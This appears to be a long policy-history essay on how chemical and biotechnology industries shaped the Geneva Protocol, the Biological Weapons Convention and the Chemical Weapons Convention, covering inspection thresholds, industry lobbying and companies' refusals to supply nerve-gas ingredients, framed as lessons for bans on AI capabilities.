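# How the chemical and biotechnology industries shaped weapons treaties, and what this implies for bans on AI capabilities

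## The chemical and biological weapons treaties and the industries they regulate

Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic substances such as chlorine or mustard agent. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, or toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Three international treaties restrict them: the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC). Only the CWC has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They visit commercial factories as well as military sites because the materials and machines used to make weapons are also used to make ink, medicine and beer. Companies that make such products therefore had a stake in how governments wrote the rules. US chemical manufacturers helped shape the CWC's inspection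 system and supported the treaty. Drug and biotechnology companies resisted routine visits under an inspection system proposed for the BWC, and the United States rejected that proposal in 2001.

### Dual-use materials and equipment

A material, machine or technique is dual-use if it has both legitimate civilian uses and weapons uses. For example, manufacturers put thiodiglycol, a solvent that contains sulfur, in ballpoint pen ink, but a single chemical step turns it into mustard agent, which damages the skin, eyes and lungs. This example comes from *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study of the treaty's effects on American companies by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served the US Congress. Nearly every chemical used in chemical weapons is also used in products such as pesticides, drugs, plastics or paints, and the production equipment is on general sale.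 Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need a large and costly industry of their own.

In biology, civilian industry and weapons programs can use the same organisms and equipment. A fermenter is a tank in which microbes multiply under controlled conditions. Drug companies use fermenters to make vaccines and brewers use them to make beer, but a weapons program could use the same tank to grow anthrax bacteria. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker (1998) noted in *Strengthening the BWC* that a militarily useful stock of mustard agent or sarin runs to many tons and needs a large plant, whereas a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria would be enough, and a small fermenter could produce them within weeks.

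Some vaccine plants even make the weapons agent. A company producing a vaccine against botulinum toxin makes the toxin in quantity and inactivates it with formaldehyde only late in the process. Until then, the plant holds the same toxin a weapons program would want, and an outsider has to work out what it is for.

### What the three treaties ban

Germany released chlorine on the battlefield in 1915, and both sides used gas for the rest of World War I. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the agreement, puts the toll at more than 100,000 deaths and more than a million casualties. The Protocol prohibits the use in war of poison gas and, at Poland's suggestion, bacteriological weapons. It leaves governments free to develop, make and store both. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate, so in practice the Protocol bans only first use among its members. France, for instance, declared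 in 1926 that the Protocol would no longer bind it toward an enemy whose forces or allies violated it. The Protocol has no provisions for checking compliance and places no obligations on factories. Germany later developed nerve agents such as tabun and sarin, and the Allies built up their own stocks of chemical weapons.

The BWC goes much further on paper. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, calls it the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The text does not expressly forbid use, but a later conference of the members declared that use would breach the treaty, since using a weapon requires possessing it.

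The BWC has no inspection system. A government that suspects another of violating the treaty can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. When Tucker wrote in 1998, the Council had never opened an investigation, and Russia, as a permanent member, could have vetoed any inspection on its own territory. Tucker thought the lack of formal monitoring had reduced the treaty to a "gentleman's agreement."

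The CWC combines a similarly broad ban with the means to verify compliance. Members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must destroy their chemical weapons and destroy or convert the plants that made them. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, reports that by August 2025 inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, and members had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared. Four countries were still outside the treaty. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed.

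That total includes only the weapons that governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. But the OPCW could never confirm that Syria had declared everything, and it documented numerous chemical attacks after Syria joined, some of which it traced to the Syrian armed forces. Inspections of declared sites did not stop a government willing to lie about the rest of its weapons program.

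### Why a ban by purpose leads inspectors into factories

Both conventions ban substances according to the purpose for which someone holds them, a rule called the general purpose criterion. Outlawing every dangerous substance would also have outlawed ink solvents and vaccine production. Article II of the CWC covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them. Any of these counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, such as domestic riot control. The BWC applies the same idea to organisms and toxins, banning types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes."

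NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, an explanation by India's national authority for the CWC, separates the holder's intent from an objective element, the types and quantities of chemicals held, which is meant to prevent abuse of the intent element. Suppose a company holds ten tons of thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ink. The stock is lawful if the company makes enough ink to use it. But if the company has no ink business and no customers for the solvent, ten tons would be hard to reconcile with any permitted purpose, whatever the owner claimed.

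The main advantage of the criterion is that it covers agents nobody has invented yet. A government cannot escape the BWC by engineering a new organism, or the CWC by synthesizing a new poison. The CWC does have three lists, called schedules, which grade chemicals by weapons risk and commercial use, but these only set reporting and inspection duties. A chemical on none of them is still a chemical weapon if someone makes it for use as one.

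Russia objected to this vagueness during 1990s talks on an inspection system for the BWC. Its delegation argued that inspectors could not judge compliance objectively without definitions of the banned agents, quantities and activities. Most other governments, including the United States, replied that any list would be incomplete and that violators would exploit the gaps. Tucker suggested keeping the broad ban and using lists only to decide what governments must report, which is roughly how the CWC works. This seems right, though it does not fully answer the Russian objection, because inspectors who used a list to choose which plants to visit would still have to judge what they found there.

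Establishing what a plant's chemicals are for requires evidence from its production records, storage tanks and order book, because a satellite photograph will not show their purpose. Earlier arms control treaties had rarely reached so far into private business. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, opened two contractor-run American plants to Soviet inspectors. When the Office of Technology Assessment studied the CWC in 1993, the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, and the treaty would also affect firms that processed or consumed chemicals without making them.

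Verification under the CWC starts with declarations, which are reports that governments file on their facilities and activities using data from companies. Production thresholds determine which plants have to report. A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly selected check of a declared site, made without any accusation. A member state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The suspected government cannot refuse, although a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request. The OPCW reported in 2025 that no government had ever requested a challenge inspection, so verification in industry has relied almost entirely on routine inspections.

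The Office of Technology Assessment found that the chemical industry's main concern about inspections was confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and other commercial data that a company wants to keep from competitors. Inspection teams would be multinational and could include people from rival economies. The office was less concerned, because industrial spies already had plenty of other methods, so inspections might add only marginally to the threat, and firms could manage the risk if they prepared. The inspection procedures, which industry experts helped design, also limit the time inspectors have and the areas they can enter.

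### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties such as the CWC bind states rather than companies, and the OPCW has no power to fine a company. A government that joins the CWC must therefore pass laws that require companies to hand over data and admit inspectors, with penalties for those that refuse. It must also set up a National Authority, an office that collects the data, deals with the OPCW and makes sure that inspections happen. A maker of thiodiglycol, for example, sends its forms to this office. The BWC has a looser version of the same arrangement. Article IV requires each member to take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory.

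A state can join the CWC without passing the laws needed to carry it out. The OPCW surveyed the 24 states that belong to a UN conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Fourteen had comprehensive laws to carry out the CWC, five had partial ones, and five had none. Three of the five states without such laws were members of the treaty.

Each link is also a place where companies can press for changes. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate had to approve the CWC, and then both houses of Congress had to pass the implementing law by simple majorities. Meanwhile, a Preparatory Commission of the signatory states was meeting in The Hague to work out the reporting forms and inspection procedures. The Office of Technology Assessment predicted in 1993 that chemical producers would not openly oppose a treaty with such strong public support, but would protect their interests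 through the implementing law and the commission's work. Measuring industry influence therefore requires studying both, because a threshold or a definition can matter more to a company than the ban itself.

Companies do most of this through trade associations. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), which became the American Chemistry Council in 2000, had 180 member companies in 1993, and they owned more than 90 percent of US chemical production capacity. The industry had 846,400 employees and about $292 billion in annual shipments. In 1992, the US had a trade surplus of about $16 billion in chemicals, while its overall merchandise trade was $96 billion in deficit. The drug industry's main association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), took part in the American debate over inspections under the BWC.

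### Chronology, 1925 to 2026

- 1925: Governments sign the Geneva Protocol on June 17. It enters into force in 1928 without the United States, where the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobby against it and the full Senate does not vote.
- 1969: President Richard Nixon renounces biological weapons and announces that he will resubmit the Protocol to the Senate.
- 1972: The BWC opens for signature on April 10.
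- 1975: The United States ratifies the Protocol and the BWC in January, and the BWC enters into force on March 26.
- 1993: The CWC opens for signature in January, after two decades of negotiation.
- 1995: BWC members start to negotiate the BWC protocol, a proposed addition to the treaty that would create declarations, visits and investigations.
- 1997: The CWC enters into force on April 29, and the OPCW begins work.
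- 2001: The United States rejects the BWC protocol.
- 2022: A BWC review conference sets up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists its seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification.
- 2023: The OPCW confirms on July 7 that the United States, the last member with a declared stockpile, has finished destroying it.
- August 2026: The BWC working group meets for the next-to-last time. It has five negotiating days left to complete its report for a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). In Syria, OPCW teams verify the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the Assad government never declared, an event covered in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*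 (2026).
- November 2026: The OPCW is missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States has not paid its dues in full. Its head says that operational activities will pause in December, reports Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

The chemical and biotechnology industries both worried about their secrets, but the chemical industry ended up backing a treaty with inspectors, while the biotechnology industry resisted routine visits. Company pressure may explain only part of this difference, because governments had secrets too. American negotiators often talked about trade secrets during the CWC talks, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that shielding national security information from foreign spies was a much greater problem. In the BWC talks, Tucker reported, PhRMA and the US Departments of Defense,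 Energy and Commerce all wanted a less intrusive system, which would better protect biodefense and military programs as well as business. Companies might have still more to lose from a ban on an AI capability if that capability were their main product.

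## Why chemical companies moved from opposing a gas ban to supporting one

In 1925, American chemical companies helped stop the United States from joining a ban on using poison gas. By 1989, their trade association had publicly pledged to work for a treaty that would also ban making the gas and would send foreign inspectors into its members' plants. Weapons work was a tiny part of the industry's business well before this change, so a loss of military sales cannot explain the change by itself.

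### The campaign against the Geneva Protocol

American politicians had recently favored a ban. At a naval conference in Washington in 1922, the United States proposed outlawing gas in war, and the Senate approved the resulting treaty without dissent. It never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. At Geneva in 1925, American delegates proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war, which led to the Geneva Protocol.

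This time the opponents organized a campaign, led by Brigadier General Amos Fries, who had run the Army's Chemical Warfare Service since 1920. It included chemical companies, veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society, whose council passed a resolution against the Protocol on August 3, 1925, less than seven weeks after governments signed it. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, a history of the campaign, describes speeches and articles from 1925 and 1926 arguing that gas was humane and shortened wars, that a ban would leave the country unprepared, and that no treaty could control a weapon that already existed. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare." Some of the Protocol's opponents had lived through gas attacks themselves.

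The White House supported the Protocol, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported it favorably, but *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* says the lobbying kept the treaty from a floor vote. In 1949 the Senate sent it back to President Harry Truman along with other neglected treaties.

It is hard to tell how much of this the companies caused. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a segment of the industry that had been heavily involved in making gas during the war lobbied against the Protocol. But an Army general led the campaign, so the companies were helping one part of the government to defeat another. The American delegation in 1922, unlike the one that negotiated the Protocol, also included a senator, which may have eased the earlier treaty's passage.

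### The chemists' reversal

The American Chemical Society changed sides in September 1970, a month after President Richard Nixon returned the Protocol to the Senate. Alan Nixon (1973), then the Society's president, recounted the history in a letter to Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. The 1970 resolution supported Richard Nixon's request for ratification and expressly replaced the Society's 1925 resolution. At that point, the Society may simply have been following the government's lead.

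By 1973 the Society wanted a stricter ban than the government did. The administration held that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or chemical herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. The Society's board voted, with one dissent, to endorse a Senate resolution in favor of ratifying the Protocol without qualification, and its council agreed that August. About 70 percent of the Society's members worked in industry, but it had no corporate members, so companies could not speak through it. The votes are therefore better evidence of what chemists thought than of what their employers wanted. The Senate approved the Protocol in December 1974, after the administration agreed to renounce most first use of herbicides and tear gas in war as a matter of national policy.

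### What weapons work earned and what it cost

The political scientist Karen Winzoski gives the best-known explanation for the companies' reversal in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (The Nonproliferation Review, 2011). She argues that chemical companies left the "iron triangle," an alliance of military officials, contractors and legislators who all gain from defense spending, largely to repair a public image that Agent Orange and other scandals had damaged. She drew on trade magazines published between 1959 and 2005, according to *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, HuffPost UK's summary of the study.

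In the early 1960s, chemical companies still funded the Armed Forces Chemical Association, a group of officers and executives that lobbied alongside the Army Chemical Corps for more money. Pentagon spending on chemical and biological warfare research rose from $35 million in 1959 to $158 million in 1964.

The industry's portion of this work was small. By Winzoski's figures, it was worth about $37 million, or about 0.13 percent of the industry's 1960 output of $27.7 billion. Winzoski thought the sum was not insignificant, and it may well have mattered to the firms that held the contracts.

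Military work began to hurt chemical companies during the Vietnam War. Dow Chemical made napalm, an incendiary weapon, and students held hundreds of demonstrations against its recruiters on American campuses in 1966 and 1967. In 1962 the Pentagon had signed contracts with ten manufacturers to develop defoliants, chemicals that strip the leaves from plants. The most notorious was Agent Orange. Making one of its ingredients also produced a dioxin, a highly toxic compound that researchers linked to cancers and to birth defects in animals. The Pentagon stopped buying herbicides from private firms in 1970.

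Pentagon-commissioned studies could not settle whether dioxin had caused returning soldiers' illnesses, but in 1984 seven companies agreed to pay $180 million to veterans and their survivors. Monsanto's share was about $83 million. The total was almost five times Winzoski's $37 million estimate for the industry's earlier weapons work. The companies then sued the federal government, their customer, to make it share the cost, and lost. Even executives who did not care about public opinion could see from this that military chemicals could be a bad business.

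The industry also had scandals unrelated to weapons during this period. At Love Canal, in New York State, Hooker Chemical had buried toxic waste on land where developers later built houses and a school. In the 1970s, residents noticed chemicals oozing through their lawns and unusually high numbers of illnesses and birth defects. In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. The company agreed in 1989 to pay $470 million in damages.

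Winzoski argues that companies with this record could not risk being known for making nerve gas as well. By 1989 the industry was worth $295 billion, and the government's latest weapons project offered $124.5 million, or about 0.04 percent of that. If bad publicity had reduced sales by the same percentage, the loss would have cancelled out the entire sum. Much of the money was going to government-run plants anyway.

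The Office of Technology Assessment also emphasized the industry's lack of an economic stake in weapons. I think this made the reversal easy but didn't prompt it, because the stake had been only 0.13 percent even when companies were lobbying for more weapons research. The harm companies could expect from taking part in weapons work, however, had grown.

### The refusals to supply binary weapons

The weapons project was a new type of nerve gas shell. The Army's existing stocks were corrosive and could leak, so the Pentagon wanted binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous ingredients apart until the weapon is fired. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the 155-millimeter artillery shell. One canister held a compound called DF, and another held isopropyl alcohol mixed with an amine. The shock of firing burst the discs between the canisters,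 and the contents reacted in flight to form sarin.

In December 1981 the Army invited manufacturers to bid for work on the chemicals needed for sarin. The Pentagon also asked large chemical companies to make an ingredient of VX, another nerve agent, but according to HuffPost UK, they all refused. The Pentagon decided to make the ingredients itself at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and in 1983 the Senate voted $35 million for a plant there. Vice President George H. W. Bush cast tie-breaking votes in the Senate to keep the program going.

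The Army still needed one commercial chemical, thionyl chloride, which is used to make pesticides and plastics. Pine Bluff used it in an early step toward DF, and the Army's supply ran out in January 1990. Only two American companies, Occidental Chemical and Mobay, made enough of it, and both refused to sell. Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) reported that the Pentagon needed 160,000 pounds by June 2 or it might lose $47 million in funding. Mobay's spokesman, Gerd Wilcke, told Time that it was "not ethical to get involved in things that could end up in chemical weapons."

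Occidental Chemical and Mobay both had other reasons to be careful. Occidental's parent company also owned Hooker, the firm that had dumped chemical waste at Love Canal. Prosecutors in Cologne were investigating Mobay's German parent, Bayer, over sales to Iran of equipment that could help make chemical weapons.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which requires companies to accept defense orders, gave the government a way to force the sale. Multinational Monitor (1990) reported that the Commerce Department had cited the act in demanding the chemical. But the Pentagon never compelled the companies to sell. According to Winzoski, this was because officials expected the companies to use a court battle to tell Americans that the Army, not the industry, was responsible for chemical weapons. Congress narrowed the power in October 1992. Under the U.S. Code, the government can now use the act's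 priority powers to make a private firm help with chemical or biological warfare only if the president, or a cabinet-level official the president designates, authorizes it.

About five weeks after the refusals, the Bush administration offered to stop producing binary weapons, and on June 1, 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to halt all production of chemical weapons. Winzoski probably gives the companies too much credit in concluding that they had left the president no other choice. The GAO found that the supplier of the shell's canisters was too far behind to meet a deadline Congress had set, and the Pine Bluff plant was almost a year late. Even with all the thionyl chloride it wanted, the Army would not have met the conditions for spending that year's money.

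Diplomacy was also moving against the program. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute written in early 1990, records that the United States had wanted to keep making binary weapons even after a treaty took effect. At a summit off Malta in December 1989, a month before the Army ran out of thionyl chloride, Bush reportedly offered to drop that demand if the Soviet Union accepted his plan for cutting stockpiles. The refusals made a troubled program harder to save, and they embarrassed a government that was asking other countries to stop selling the same kinds of chemicals.

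### Scandals over Iraq and Libya

By then, chemical companies were also in trouble for what some of them had sold abroad. A UN team concluded in 1984 that mustard agent, and probably the nerve agent tabun, had been used in the Iran-Iraq War. Later missions found evidence that Iraq was responsible. In March 1988 Iraq attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, which caused an international outcry, according to UNIDIR.

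Journalists and investigators then began to ask where the materials came from. In January 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient* reported that American officials blamed West Germany's lax export rules for letting its firms sell chemicals, hardware and technology to developing countries that were building gas plants. It covered a prosecution in Baltimore that gave the first sign that American companies, too, might have helped Iran and Iraq.

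The Libyan case was worse for the industry because it involved a whole factory. The Sussex-Harvard CBW chronology's *News Chronology December 1988 through March 1989* (1989) records an apparent US State Department leak in December 1988 alleging that West German companies had provided hundreds of tons of ingredients for a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, Libya. A month later, American officials told reporters that the German manufacturer Imhausen-Chemie had helped build the plant.

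These stories made it hard for companies to argue that chemical weapons were only a problem for governments. They also led to new trade restrictions. The Commerce Department banned American firms from selling weapons ingredients to Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, and the US government pressed other industrial countries to do the same. According to Newsweek, the government also persuaded a German and an Indian firm to abandon a sale of 257 tons of thionyl chloride to Iran. That was more than three times the amount the US Army was trying to buy from Occidental and Mobay.

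### From the CMA's first support to the Canberra conference

The CMA had begun to support a global ban in 1978, long before these revelations. The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they would lose no military business under a ban. The association thought it would do better to help shape the treaty than to wait for governments to finish it. Supporting a ban would also help the industry's image, and opposing one would badly damage it.

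The CMA's board formalized this support in October 1987 by adopting a policy that committed the industry to work for the treaty. The association also set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten large companies, which met regularly with American officials to discuss unresolved points in the negotiations. The CMA wanted enough inspection to deter governments from making weapons in secret, but not so much that it would disrupt ordinary business.

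Some companies in other countries were less willing to accept inspections. In September 1989 the Australian government hosted a conference in Canberra for diplomats and chemical manufacturers. About 400 delegates from more than 60 countries attended, including representatives of companies that together had roughly 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity.

Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia issued a joint statement there, promising to work with governments toward a global ban and expressing their "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare." An Australian industry delegate told the Los Angeles Times (*Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*) that the world's chemical industry had never made a joint statement on any subject. The statement had taken months of private negotiation, and the last holdouts were developing countries that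 feared a ban would slow their economic growth.

The pledge was easy to endorse. According to the newspaper, the parties to it included Iran and Iraq, as well as European industries with links to Libya's weapons program. Libya and Syria stayed away. More practically, the conference also created an international industry forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the treaty's negotiators. When the Army tried to buy thionyl chloride four months later, any American company that sold it would have been breaking a public promise.

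### Reputation or control over the rules

Winzoski and the Office of Technology Assessment both trace the change to public anger over Vietnam and include public relations among the industry's motives. They differ over how much of the industry's support came from wanting to look better and how much from wanting to influence rules that were coming anyway.

Companies' refusals to sell chemicals to the Army are the best evidence that concern for their reputation influenced their position. When companies refused in 1981, the treaty was more than a decade from completion, and selling a few chemicals would have had no direct effect on its inspection rules. A firm that cared only about those rules could have taken the contract and let the CMA represent it in Geneva. In 1990, Occidental and Mobay kept refusing even when officials threatened to compel them to sell.

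The CMA's first support for a ban and the 1981 refusals both came before Bhopal and the Agent Orange settlement, so those two events can't have started the change. They can help explain why the industry became more active in 1987, but only napalm, the controversy over Agent Orange and the first news from Love Canal came early enough to explain the earlier shift. Winzoski's reliance on trade magazines is another weakness, because executives speaking to them have much more reason to mention public concern than legal exposure or thin profit margins.

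A wish for control explains what the industry did after changing sides better than a wish for good publicity does. Signing the Canberra statement would have been enough for that, but the CMA and its foreign counterparts worked for years on the details of inspections and won limits on how intrusive they could be. In 1991 they also asked negotiators to open many more plants to inspection, which would have spread the burden to competitors in other countries.

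A treaty could also bring commercial benefits. The Office of Technology Assessment expected it to lead eventually to looser American controls on exports to other members, and thought this would give companies a strong incentive to support it. That incentive would have been stronger after the Iraqi and Libyan scandals, when governments were adding their own restrictions.

Winzoski's 2007 dissertation, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, concluded that companies involved in defense could pursue "more enlightened ends" than profit. Her 2011 article instead emphasizes a more ordinary idea from research on regulation, that an industry will accept costly rules if they repair its image and raise its long-run profits. The later explanation fits the evidence better because it does not require knowing whether Mobay's executives really objected to nerve gas. It also allows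 for the possibility that companies wanted to control the rules, since badly written inspection rules could have cost them more than they gained from a better image.

On balance, reputation and the fear of lawsuits seem to explain why companies gave up weapons work and stopped defending it, while the wish for control explains why they put so much effort into the treaty. Neither motive had to outweigh much revenue, because nerve gas brought in less than a thousandth of the industry's sales. If it had brought in a tenth, a bad image would probably not have been enough to make companies give it up.

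## Which chemical plants must report, and how industry shaped the rules

Chemical companies had promised to support a ban, but the burden on them would depend on details, such as how many tonnes of a chemical a plant could make before it had to report. These thresholds determine which plants the OPCW knows about and which its inspectors can visit. The industry pressed for limits on what inspectors could do inside a plant, but in 1991 it also asked negotiators to open more plants to inspection than governments were willing to accept.

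### How company data leads to an inspection

Each year, a company checks its own records to see whether the amounts of certain chemicals it made, and in some cases processed or used, exceeded the treaty's thresholds. If so, it sends a form to its country's National Authority, which combines the data from all the country's companies into a declaration for the OPCW. According to an explanation of India's implementing law on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, the National Authority must also check that declarations are accurate, consistent and complete.

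A government must submit its first declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and must report on the previous year by around the end of each March. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that American regulators usually gave companies more time to report, so some firms might have to change their accounting systems to meet the treaty's deadlines.

How much a company has to disclose depends on the chemical. For a Schedule 2 chemical, it reports the total amounts it made, processed, used, imported and exported, and what they were for. For a Schedule 3 chemical, it must also state the purpose, but it can give the amount made as a range, such as 30 to 200 tonnes. A company that makes unlisted chemicals describes the site's main activities and gives the approximate number of plants there and a rough range for their output, but it doesn't have to name the chemicals.

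A site can contain several plants, and negotiators argued at length about whether the rules should refer to sites or plants. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the talks listed this among the technical questions that had become surprisingly political. Under the agreed rules, governments declare whole sites, which reduces paperwork, but inspectors concentrate on the relevant plants, which limits interference with the rest of the business.

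The OPCW's staff then choose which sites to inspect. They inspect every site above the Schedule 2 inspection threshold at least once, and decide how often to return based on factors such as how toxic its chemicals are and how easily it could switch to making weapons agents. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, they select sites at random, typically with a computer program that gives weight to a fair geographical spread and to what the staff know about each site.

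The treaty also caps the number of these random inspections. In any year, a country can receive at most three plus 5 percent of the sites it has declared in the two groups, and never more than 20. A country with 40 such sites can therefore receive up to five inspections, or one for every eight sites. The limit of 20 is reached at 340 sites, so a country with 1,000 sites can receive at most one inspection for every 50. Large chemical industries, such as the American one, benefit most from this cap.

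### The thresholds and an example

The thresholds below are annual amounts from the treaty text published by the OPCW. A tonne is a metric ton, about 2,200 pounds.

| Category | Typical commercial uses | Must report above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents, such as sarin and mustard agent, and their final ingredients | Almost none, apart from a few cancer drugs and medical research | 100 grams made for research, medicine or drugs; any amount made for defense against chemical weapons | Every facility that must report |
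| Schedule 2: BZ, a hallucinogen | Very limited | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals, such as amiton | Limited, including pesticides | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients, such as thiodiglycol | Ink, plastics, drugs, electronics | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: high-volume chemicals, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide | Plastics, pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
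| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Pesticides, drugs | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |
| All unlisted organic chemicals | Detergents, dyes, flavorings, plastics | 200 tonnes in total at one site | 200 tonnes in total at one site |

The last two rows cover what the treaty calls other chemical production facilities. These plants make organic (carbon-based) chemicals that are on none of the schedules, but someone could adapt the plants to make weapons agents. Burck and Snyder (1995), in *CWC Industry Outreach III*, a record of US government seminars for chemical companies, explain that negotiators wanted to cover plants that could produce militarily significant quantities of agents or their ingredients. The rules are stricter for plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because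 these elements are basic building blocks of chemical weapons. Mustard agent contains sulfur, and sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine.

Suppose three plants on separate sites each make 45 tonnes of a chemical a year. The first makes thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that is one step away from mustard agent. The second makes phosgene, a World War I poison gas that is now a common industrial chemical. The third makes a phosphorus compound that is not on any of the schedules.

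All three must report, but only the thiodiglycol plant is open to routine inspection, because its output is well above the 10-tonne threshold. It will receive a first visit and then up to two inspections a year. The phosgene plant would have to make more than four times as much before inspectors could routinely visit.

The phosphorus plant is also too small for routine inspection on its own. But if another plant on the same site makes 160 tonnes of an unlisted dye, the total comes to 205 tonnes and the site enters the random draw. Inspectors would pay particular attention to the phosphorus plant, even though the site would not have qualified without the dye. Any of the three plants could also face a challenge inspection, whatever its output.

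Inspectors visit the plant making an ink solvent and not the one making a poison gas because industry makes phosgene and similar gases by the million tonnes, and a 10-tonne threshold would bring in many plants with nothing to hide. The rules are also lenient towards companies that buy these gases. Schedule 3 does not require a plastics maker to report the phosgene it uses or accept inspections, however much it uses, although its own products might put it in the unlisted category. By contrast, an ink maker that uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must report it and can receive inspectors.

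Scientists outside government and industry did some of the early technical work behind these rules. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recalls that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) hosted Eastern and Western experts from 1970 to 1972 to study whether keeping accounts of phosphorus could show that nobody was making nerve agents. Later that decade, Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, organized visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden. In 1991, SIPRI and Pugwash published a study that used thiodiglycol as an example to work out how dual-use chemicals could be inspected.

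### What the exemptions leave out, and who wanted them

Lower thresholds would cover more plants that a government could misuse, but more companies would have to file reports, and the OPCW would have to divide its inspectors among more sites.

The extra paperwork mattered little to the largest companies. The Office of Technology Assessment described a chemical manufacturer with about 50,000 employees, of whom some 1,700 already spent most of their time supplying data to federal and state regulators. Small firms had a harder time, especially those that made batches of chemicals to order and often changed products. The United States had about 230 custom chemical companies, most with fewer than 100 employees.

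It is hard to establish who pressed for each threshold. The chairman wrote in his note that most delegations had long agreed that Schedule 2 plants deserved the most attention, and that the numbers for them were settled. Schedule 3 was more contentious. The chairman chose inspection thresholds near the high end of the figures under discussion and covered only producers, although several delegations had consistently questioned provisions like these. He drew on a paper that twelve governments had submitted three weeks earlier. High thresholds suited companies, but the note does not attribute them to industry.

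Sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives do not have to report as makers of unlisted chemicals. Hydrocarbons, which contain only carbon and hydrogen, include most of what an oil refinery produces. The Office of Technology Assessment gave practical reasons for both exclusions. Excluding hydrocarbons kept refineries out of the system, and other regulations already covered explosives. Refiners and explosives makers benefited, but the office did not say that they had asked for the exclusions. Excluding refineries probably reduces coverage only slightly, since a refinery that also makes a few hundred tonnes of a chemical such as an alcohol is not exempt.

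Diluted chemicals are harder to regulate. Suppose a company makes 100 tonnes of ink a year, and the ink is 5 percent thiodiglycol. Those five tonnes of thiodiglycol exceed the reporting threshold, but anyone who wanted to make mustard agent from the ink would first have to extract the thiodiglycol. The treaty generally exempts mixtures from reporting if they contain a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, unless the chemical is easy enough to recover, and there is enough of it, to pose a risk. The treaty doesn't set a percentage, so the company would have had to wait for the members to approve guidelines before it knew whether it had to report.

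The exemption for mixtures at least fits what American industry was worried about. Will Carpenter (1992), a Monsanto vice president who chaired the CMA's Chemical Weapons Work Group, wrote to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson about a proposal on riot control agents and other disabling chemicals. He pointed out that aspirin would qualify as a toxic chemical under the definitions, and warned that a "bureaucratic nightmare" could follow if national authorities asked companies to list all their toxic chemicals. In the same letter, he insisted on inspections that would deter cheats by making them fear detection. His complaint was about useless reporting, and he thought even a treaty flawed on this issue would be better than none.

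There is better evidence that industry influenced how inspections work. According to Burck and Snyder's seminar script, American negotiators repeatedly consulted companies and defended the companies' positions on trade secrets, limits to intrusiveness and facility agreements, which set the terms for inspecting a particular site. The government was speaking to companies whose cooperation it needed, so it had a reason to play up what it had done for them. Even so, it did not list any of the thresholds as something it had done for industry.

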